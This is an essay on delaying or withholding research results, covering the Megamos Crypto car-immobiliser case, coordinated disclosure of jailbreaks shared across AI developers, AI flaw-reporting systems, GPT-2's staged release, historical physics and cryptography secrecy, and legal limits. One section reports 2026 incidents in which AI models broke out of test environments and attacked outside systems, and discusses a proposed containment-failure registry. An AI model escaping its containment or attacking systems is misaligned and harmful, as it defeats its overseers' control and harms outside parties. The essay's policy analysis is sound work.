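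The researchers told the Swiss chip maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security Symposium. (The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* gives the date as May 2012, but the paper gives November.) The French company Thales had designed the encryption method, EM put it on a chip, Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen and other manufacturers installed the immobiliser in their cars. According to Communications of the ACM, EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only on 23 May 2013.

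Volkswagen asked the researchers to redact the paper, and they refused. Garcia had by then moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England. On 25 June the High Court temporarily banned publication of key sections of the paper. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a law student's note on the case, explains that the claim was for breach of confidence. The researchers had extracted the encryption method from software for a commercial tool called Tango Programmer, and the judge thought that doubts about the software's legitimacy would probably help the companies win at trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

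Five years earlier, a Dutch judge had ruled the other way on another Radboud paper, about flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in public transport cards. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) announced that the judge had allowed publication because scientific results are important in a democratic society. According to Communications of the ACM, he also thought the researchers had been careful in disclosing the flaws to the chip's maker.

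USENIX announced in *Fully supports authors of academic paper barred from publication* (2013) that Verdult would still give a talk, but could not discuss the flaw itself. The researchers published a hash of the final paper in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto Wirelessly Lockpicking a Vehicle Immobilizer Hash* to show that the work already existed. A hash can later prove who had a result first without revealing it.

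The paper finally appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. According to Bitdefender, Verdult said the sentence explicitly described a component. Even this small change means the published version no longer matches the hash, so anyone checking the researchers' claim needs the original.

### What the delay achieved

The published version of *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three attacks. Two exploited poor settings, such as easily guessed keys, and the researchers understood that the industry had taken measures against both, though they do not say when. EM had known about the flaws since 2012, so the private report may have done more than the injunction to prompt these measures.

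The third attack exploited a flaw in the encryption method that only a complete redesign could fix. Manufacturers could have switched to a better chip in new cars for a dollar or less each, but owners of existing cars could not download a new key. The Conversation argued that the injunction had neither made the cars more secure nor stopped the information from circulating.

The delay may have kept the attacks from some thieves. But Bitdefender reports that software containing the encryption method had been available online since 2009, so thieves could have found the weaknesses themselves. The 2015 paper explains how owners could close one of the weaknesses with suitable equipment. If the blocked version contained the same advice, the court also kept it from owners for two years.

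The dispute may have discouraged other researchers from warning manufacturers early. A Radboud academic who was closely involved told the Dutch magazine Computable that he could live with the change to the text. But he regretted the lost time, money and effort, and said the case did not encourage people to report flaws only to a manufacturer.

### Weaknesses shared by many AI models

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can repair the flaw for everyone. Some AI weaknesses meet this condition, despite Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about comparing AI with software. But a jailbreak may work on models from many developers because they train their models in similar ways. No single company can then repair the flaw for everyone, and the researcher has to find and warn each affected developer.

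Suppose that each developer independently has a 90% chance of finishing its repair within 90 days and a 2% chance of leaking the report. If ten developers receive the report, there is only a 35% chance that all of them finish on time, and an 18% chance that at least one leaks it. These numbers are invented, but with any similar figures, the risks of delays and leaks grow as more developers are told. Leaving out the slowest or least trusted developers reduces the risk of a leak but leaves their users unprotected when the paper appears.

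Developers may also do nothing when a flaw is reported to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) mentions that a team led by Nicholas Boucher told several companies about a hidden-character attack on their language software. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

Even a willing developer may manage only a partial repair, because attackers may get around a block on a jailbreak's exact wording by rephrasing it. The developer and the researcher therefore need to agree on what counts as a repair. They could, for example, require that a skilled tester now needs hours instead of minutes to succeed.

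### Where to report an AI flaw

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to general-purpose AI through standard report forms, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central way to pass each report to everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports by labelling them and letting organisations subscribe to the labels they need. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

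Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no way to report a security flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The policies also tend to exclude the weaknesses that matter most for AI safety. They found that model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) was in scope in 90% of cases, but jailbreaks were in scope in only 27%. A researcher who follows the official rules may therefore find that a company does not accept the report.

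Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 of the best-known reporting systems. The table shows eight of them.

| Reporting system | Products covered | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
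| OpenAI's content reports | Its own | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | 15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could affect both. Only the CERT and Google forms include a field for whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who handle reports consider this information critical for deciding what to fix first.

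Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI in response, with advice from 49 experts. It lets a researcher send one form to several developers, databases and coordination centres. The form has only six required fields, and the system does not store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The researcher still has to agree on a disclosure date with everyone who receives the report.

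### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried another kind of delay in 2019 with GPT-2. It published the paper and a small version of the model in February, then released larger versions in stages. The table gives the size of each version in parameters, or weights.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could write convincing text, which people might misuse for fake news or spam |
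| May | 355 million | Outside partners would receive larger versions to study misuse and detection |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | There was no strong evidence of misuse, and a detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text |

OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study the risk, but they could not tell whether it had prevented misuse or whether few people had wanted to misuse the model. The detector was also too weak to solve the problem by itself, since it would miss about 50,000 of every million fake messages.

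Researchers disagreed on whether such delays were a good idea. After the dinner in March 2019, Leibowicz and colleagues asked 20 AI researchers about rules for publication. Some favoured openness in almost all cases, while others preferred a review before publication or sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards rather than rules invented by each organisation.

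Developers have since moved away from releasing a series of ever larger models for download. In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its next model, on its own servers and sold access to it. Many developers now do the same with their strongest models, and a staged release usually means giving more customers access over time. Keeping the weights lets the developer change the safeguards after launch, but outside researchers can examine the model only as far as the developer allows.

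### Publication delays at AI laboratories

Laboratories also delay papers for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security flaws, and said that it publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws.

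The six-month embargo looks mainly commercial. It applied to a whole class of papers, whether or not they contained a hazard, and six months is a long time for a competitor to go without a new method. A safety embargo should last until a particular flaw is fixed. Microsoft's researchers, for example, held back their findings about redesigned proteins until DNA companies had improved their screening software.

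Laboratories often withhold research for both safety and commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's design and cited both competition and safety. A laboratory could make such decisions easier to judge by stating what harm it expects, who is working on a defence and what event will end the delay. If it can't name anyone who will use the delay to work on a defence, the delay probably has little to do with safety.

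### A proposed registry of containment failures

Developers can also delay reporting their own accidents. In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI models had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. On 13 October hundreds of scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded with an open letter, warning that "such incidents will continue to occur" without immediate changes (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*).

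The letter calls for an international body to set standards for containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Developers would have to report failures to this body, which would later publish them, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). The published list has 406 signatures. The body does not exist, and the letter gives it no legal power over any company.

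The registry would work as an embargo that starts with a compulsory report. A developer could repair its test environment before attackers read about the gap, but it could not keep the failure to itself. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the letter, compares this with aviation, where the whole industry learns from each accident. The comparison is reasonable for mistakes that many laboratories could make. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who did not sign, also regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures and not as evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. His view is compatible with a registry, since other engineers can learn from an engineering failure.

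A registry that relies on companies' own accounts could miss the cause of an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the power to demand information for its investigations and to coordinate an emergency response. This would probably produce better evidence, but it requires a law in each country. The open letter's plan is less demanding, and Walsh argues that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

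### Who sets the deadline, and what ends it

The developer knows best how long a repair will take, but it has a reason to ask for more time than it needs. The author may want to publish too soon. A conference could set a default embargo, such as 90 days, and let a coordination centre decide on extensions. If a weakness affects several developers, the embargo should start when the first of them receives the report. Otherwise it would restart each time another affected developer was found.

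Everyone involved should agree in advance on what ends the embargo early. The best reason is that every affected company has fixed the flaw. Other reasons are a leak, a paper by another group on the same flaw, and evidence that attackers already use the method. In January 2018, the companies and researchers working on Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from several makers, published six days early because outsiders had begun to work out the flaws. Often only a model's developers can see whether attackers are using a jailbreak, so the agreement should require them to tell the authors.

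If the developer never releases a fix, repeated extensions can turn an embargo into permanent secrecy without anyone deciding on it. A developer that wants more time should therefore have to show what it has done so far and what it will get done in the next month. If it can't, the authors can at least publish a warning that names the affected models, and decide separately whether to keep the method behind gated access. A hospital or company running a downloaded model can then add its own filters or stop using the model without waiting for a fix.

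## Voluntary agreements among researchers to withhold results

When several groups have found the same result, an embargo works only if all of them observe it, because once one group publishes, the others achieve nothing by staying silent. Researchers have sometimes tried to prevent this by agreeing voluntarily on what to withhold. American physicists kept such an agreement during the Second World War. Cryptographers let a similar one lapse in the 1980s, and AI safety researchers have so far made rules mainly for their own organisations.

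### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous result can come out even if every group that holds it is careful and means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that ten groups have a result that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. In general, with *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of misjudging the result,

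chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Number of groups | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

The most optimistic group effectively decides whether a result is published, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. Economists see the same effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

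The model assumes that one publication is enough to do the harm, and that every group wants what is best for everyone, relies only on its own judgement, and makes errors independent of the others'. Real researchers also want credit, which makes early publication more likely than the formula predicts. But their errors are seldom independent, because they read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful publication would fall back to 10%.

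### What changes when groups consult each other

The groups could agree that none will publish unless a set number of them approve. The table uses the same ten groups and adds a 10% chance that each group wrongly judges a safe result to be dangerous.

| Groups that must approve | Harmful result published | Safe result blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Almost never |
| Two | 26% | Almost never |
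| Six (a majority) | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost never | 65% |

Even a single second opinion helps a great deal. A majority vote works best, although it helps less when the groups share the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic group then decides. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

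Voting requires the groups to know about each other. If they don't, each can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, a lone researcher should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four researchers should do so only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero. Researchers could also ask themselves how a vote would go if they held one, though both methods require them to distrust their own judgement when they feel most confident in it.

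Consultation is also harder when groups disagree about whether to release information, because they have to share some of the information to discuss it. They may still disagree after a full discussion.

The main objection is that many people who acted against their colleagues' wishes turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection and notes that the original paper concedes much of the historical case. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that some extra independence did them good. They think the curse may be a greater danger now because modern science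 rewards originality and being first. This is plausible for publication in AI, where authors can post a preprint without asking anyone.

### Szilard's appeal in 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons, it could lead to a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared something like this since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to withhold their results.

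Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" He and Szilard both believed they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought a careful scientist should play it down, while Szilard thought a careful scientist should assume it would work.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, and told him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but then asked the journal to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a plan:

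1. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they could prove when they made a discovery.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication would do no harm.
3. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two prominent British physicists backed the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted it would work but agreed to take part. The editor of the *Physical Review* was also involved.

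Joliot's team refused. It believed that a bomb was many years away, and Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The team also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. Its members strongly doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken press release had led them to think that Americans were already announcing the key results.

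Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment. An agreement between two groups should have been fairly easy to reach, but both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on it.

The French published again on 22 April, estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's plan might only have delayed this research, since German physicists already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves.

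### The physicists' review committee

Szilard kept trying to limit publication after the war began. In early 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but agreed after a senior colleague at Columbia, George Pegram, made the same request. The US government left the matter to the scientists. When Szilard raised it with the official uranium committee in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

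Researchers needed a common system for withholding results because individual authors could not always recognise a hazard. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper that predicted how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection with fission.

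Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Meanwhile, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a review committee to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, released in 1945, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around early June. Editors who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee. He usually circulated it to five other scientists, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor whether to print it.

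In return, Breit told the authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had suggested also paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet made their names.

Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the voluntary system six months earlier, but that the country was now nearly at war. The Smyth Report calls the system "very successful in preventing publication" and stresses that it was entirely voluntary. It was soon needed less, because most American physicists joined war work, where secrecy was compulsory, and the number of papers sent to the committee fell almost to zero.

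Researchers who withheld their papers during the Second World War had to wait until it ended to receive credit. According to a review of a history of nuclear secrecy in Inference (2021), the chemist Glenn Seaborg's group submitted two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war. The *Physical Review* published the withheld studies in 1946, after leading physicists had debated the timing by letter that spring, according to APS News (2024).

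### Flerov and the missing articles

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals in 1942 and found no articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

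Flerov had good reason to notice the gap, since he would have expected replies to his own discovery. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the paper directly concerned hundreds of nuclear physicists but disappeared from public discussion after publication.

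Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies also reported on the Western work, and the authorities recalled him from the front only in 1943. But his inference was correct. A group that stops publishing on a subject tells attentive rivals that the subject matters. If every paper on a certain kind of jailbreak disappeared from AI conferences in the same year, other developers could draw a similar conclusion. Organisers can reduce the signal by withholding only the dangerous parts and continuing to publish harmless work on the same subject. Breit's committee let some papers through, but by 1942 few physicists were writing any.

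### Whether secrecy misled the German project

Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon is the best-known example of a withheld result that may have changed history. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project concentrated on heavy water. Weart suggests that the Germans could have taken a different approach if Fermi had published his much lower figure.

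*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) tested the usual story by recalculating the wartime results with modern data. The table gives the neutron absorption of each material in millibarns, a unit for the probability that a nucleus captures a neutron, and lower values are better.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
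| German graphite from Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purest American graphite, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 4.9 (Fermi, 1942) | 3.2 |

Bothe overestimated how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons, partly because he did not know that his graphite contained boron, which absorbs them very strongly. But his graphite did contain more boron than any that Fermi considered, and a reactor built with it would have been impractically large.

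German scientists also found out about the boron without Fermi's help, when Wilhelm Hanle reported it to the project in April 1941. When the army reviewed the work in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but considered it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, heated it to higher temperatures and gave the work the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and urgently needed the coke it had for steel. Park and colleagues conclude that abandoning graphite was rational given these shortages.

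Their argument about Bothe's supposed mistake greatly weakens the claim that Fermi's silence misled Germany, though it does not directly address secrecy. German physicists would have learned from a published figure in 1940 that pure carbon was promising, and they might have started looking for a cleaner source earlier, but they would still have had to find one. Even Fermi's original figure of 3.0 was unreliable. Park and colleagues think that he came so close to the true value almost certainly by mistake, and Szilard still considered other moderators more promising in February 1941.

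Voluntary secrecy in 1940 may have mattered more for other papers, such as Turner's on plutonium. Historians can show that the committee kept results out of print, but it is much harder to show what Germany would have done with them.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish important work on cryptography, the science of codes. Governments had previously done most of this research in secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would help other countries improve their codes.

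In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) before its symposium on information theory at Cornell University that October. He warned that presenting or publishing some cryptography papers could break arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a member of the institute and did not mention that he worked for the National Security Agency. The IEEE left it to the authors to make sure they obeyed the law.

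Martin Hellman of Stanford University had planned for two of his students to present their joint work. A university lawyer advised him to give the talks himself because Stanford could more easily defend a professor, so he did, with the students standing beside him. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The talks went ahead, but the letter made many researchers suspicious of the agency.

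The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise, and at his request the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with members from scientific societies, universities and the NSA. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA. The agency would ask for changes or delays where it saw a danger and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers would not have to follow the advice.

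George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He argued that even voluntary restraints would damage research, and that businesses and private citizens increasingly needed good cryptography to protect information held on computers. He had personal reasons to distrust the government, which had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

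Some researchers submitted papers under the scheme, and the agency objected to only a few. But many cryptographers never took part, and the field soon had its own annual conferences and a growing number of researchers abroad who had no reason to consult an American intelligence agency. Voluntary review lost its importance over the 1980s.

An incident in 1989 showed how little protection voluntary withholding gave by then. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers and a former student of Hellman's. Copies had already circulated among specialists. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained one and posted it on the internet, which made the paper public even if everyone else with a copy withheld it.

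Later events support Davida's argument about civilian needs, since online banking and shopping depend on cryptography that researchers developed and attacked in public. It is still unclear whether the NSA was wrong about particular papers, because the agency could not explain its fears in detail without revealing which codes it could break.

### Partnership on AI's attempt at common norms

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 started a similar debate among AI researchers. Partnership on AI spent the next two years looking for rules that the whole field could accept. It described several ways in which isolated restraint can fail:

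- a competitor launches a similar system while a cautious group is still working on safeguards
- a conference rejects a paper because its authors withheld data that the rules require them to release
- a researcher who keeps a discovery quiet loses the credit for it
- a talented young researcher avoids careful organisations because they publish less.

One of its ideas was a pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities, who would advise on difficult cases under confidentiality agreements. Groups that followed the advice might receive a stamp of approval. The pool would have resembled Breit's committee, but with much broader expertise and no journal editors to enforce its decisions.

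The work ended in a 2021 white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, including that authors discuss the possible consequences of their work and that conferences review risky papers separately. The recommendations did not create a body that could ask competing laboratories to withhold the same result. Even a laboratory that wanted to wait might not have been able to. Leibowicz and colleagues report that several participants in their 2019 dinner worried that news leaks would force an organisation to publish before it was ready.

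### MIRI and Conjecture

Some AI safety organisations began withholding results without waiting for the rest of the field. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, wanted to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. MIRI continued to publish some of its theoretical work.

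In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had started under this policy had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI later began to publish long discussions of its views on AI risk, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its main work. Research often fails for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so this outcome is little evidence for or against withholding results. But because the work was unpublished, outsiders could not correct it while it was under way or learn much from its failure.

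Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, designed a more detailed system. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers discoveries that would make AI systems more capable and sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | How to make it less restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | All members of the project and a coordinator must agree |
| Private | Specified groups, such as the company or another laboratory | All members must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
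| Public | Everyone | – |

At Conjecture, any project that might conceivably make AI more capable is secret by default. A coordinator, initially the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project. People normally share restricted information by word of mouth rather than in writing. Anyone who deliberately leaks information loses their job, including senior managers. The policy also forbids telling outsiders that the company is interested in certain published techniques, because that would draw attention to those techniques.

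Conjecture justifies these limits with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them do.

The rule for publishing has the opposite weakness, since any project member can block publication. If a project has six members, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless release, there is a 47% chance that at least one does. The outside advisers cannot overrule an objection, because the policy requires the members' approval as well as theirs. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still recruiting these advisers.

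Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules so that they could trust each other with secrets. It planned to review the system every quarter, but it published the policy at the start of the trial, before it had results. The main penalty for an outside partner who leaked would be a damaged reputation. Conjecture thought this was enough in a small field, but it may become less effective as the field grows.

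### Proposals for a shared private space

Rules like Conjecture's help an organisation contain its own secrets but do little for an independent researcher who discovers something worrying and has nobody to tell. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a forum post from 2022, proposed a central hub for such people. Anyone could submit a question, a paper or code, but only approved people could read it, and the most sensitive material would go to a handful of readers. Confidentiality contracts would reassure companies. Some readers would look for connections between submissions and tell researchers whether they were duplicating someone else's work.

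The author then asked about a dozen people in the field what they thought. Many said the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had. The author also came to expect that people at large organisations would submit only what they would have published openly anyway. Nobody was enthusiastic about coordinating, and the author doubted that it made sense to pay highly trusted experts to do that instead of research.

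In January 2023 another researcher suggested a simpler arrangement, in which an AI safety laboratory would run a single private workspace and all members could see everything in it. Nobody would have to manage different levels of access, and the researcher was confident that others in the field would use it. But each new member could leak all the material, so the workspace would have to stay small or exclude the most dangerous ideas. The people behind both proposals were describing a need they felt themselves, and none of them reported a working system.

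### Why one agreement held

The physicists' agreement of 1940 had several advantages that the other attempts lacked.

| Attempt | Who had to cooperate | Shared threat | Reviewer | Credit for delayed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in four countries | Szilard feared a bomb soon; Fermi, Bohr and Joliot doubted it | None | Journals would record the date |
| Fission, 1940 onwards | American journals and physicists | A war with Germany | Fellow scientists | Later publication, with the original date |
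| Cryptography, 1981 | Researchers in a growing international field | The NSA saw one; many researchers did not | An intelligence agency | None beyond eventual publication |
| MIRI, 2018 | One organisation | Its staff largely agreed | Its own staff | None outside the organisation |
| Conjecture, 2022 | One company and its partners | Its staff largely agreed | A coordinator and outside advisers | None described |
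| Private hub, 2022 | Anyone in AI safety | Many saw one | Nobody volunteered | None described |

Breit's ability to work through editors probably mattered more than the small number of groups, since the 1939 plan failed with only two groups doing the crucial experiment. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of the *Physical Review*, so he did not need to persuade every author separately. AI researchers can put papers online themselves, and an agreement among conferences would not cover anyone who did.

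The war also led Lawrence to accept secrecy in 1940 that he would have rejected a few months earlier, although the scientific case for it had changed much less than the military situation. AI researchers today disagree about the danger much as Fermi and Szilard did in 1939. An agreement limited to a hazard that almost everyone recognises, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, therefore has a better chance of succeeding than one covering everything that might make AI more powerful.

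Reviewers need the authors' trust as well as expertise. The scientists on Breit's committee had nothing to gain from suppressing a colleague's paper. The NSA had a professional interest in weak codes, so cryptographers could not be sure that its objections served the public. An AI company that reviewed a competitor's papers would face the same suspicion. Academics and government institutes are better placed to earn authors' trust, but they would have to do the work that nobody wanted to do for the private hub.

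## Legal restrictions on publication and attendance

A voluntary agreement fails when one group refuses to join it, but a government can threaten that group with fines or prison. It can block a paper's publication or bar people from a meeting. Most examples here are American because US law on the subject is unusually detailed and the foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

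The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a whole subject secret by default. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium and plutonium that fuel them, and on using those materials to generate power. The data stayed secret until the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, but secrecy is still the default. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research. It notes that, unlike other classified information, nuclear secrets can originate with private citizens, even by accident.

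In 1979 the government tried to enforce this against a journalist. Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, had used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy saw a draft and asked for cuts, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

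American courts rarely stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. But on 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom of speech for a while, whereas wrongly ruling for it could contribute to a nuclear war.

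The magazine replied that the First Amendment does not allow the government to own an idea that a citizen has worked out from public information. It also had trouble defending itself, because its lawyers could read the secret evidence in the case but could not discuss it with the editors, who had declined security clearances.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter and sent copies to several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, which led the government to drop the case the next day. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No appeal court ruled on the injunction, and Scher and colleagues describe the constitutional status of privately created nuclear secrets as unresolved.

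The injunction delayed one article by about six months. It also drew attention to the article as something worth suppressing, the attention hazard Bostrom warns about, and the publicity encouraged amateurs such as Hansen. A court order against one AI laboratory would probably work no better if several other groups could find the same result.

No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created. Officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of what a private laboratory discovers. Tests of whether AI models can provide information about nuclear weapons are an exception. If a model correctly describes part of a weapon's design, its answer may be secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, even though no government employee wrote it.

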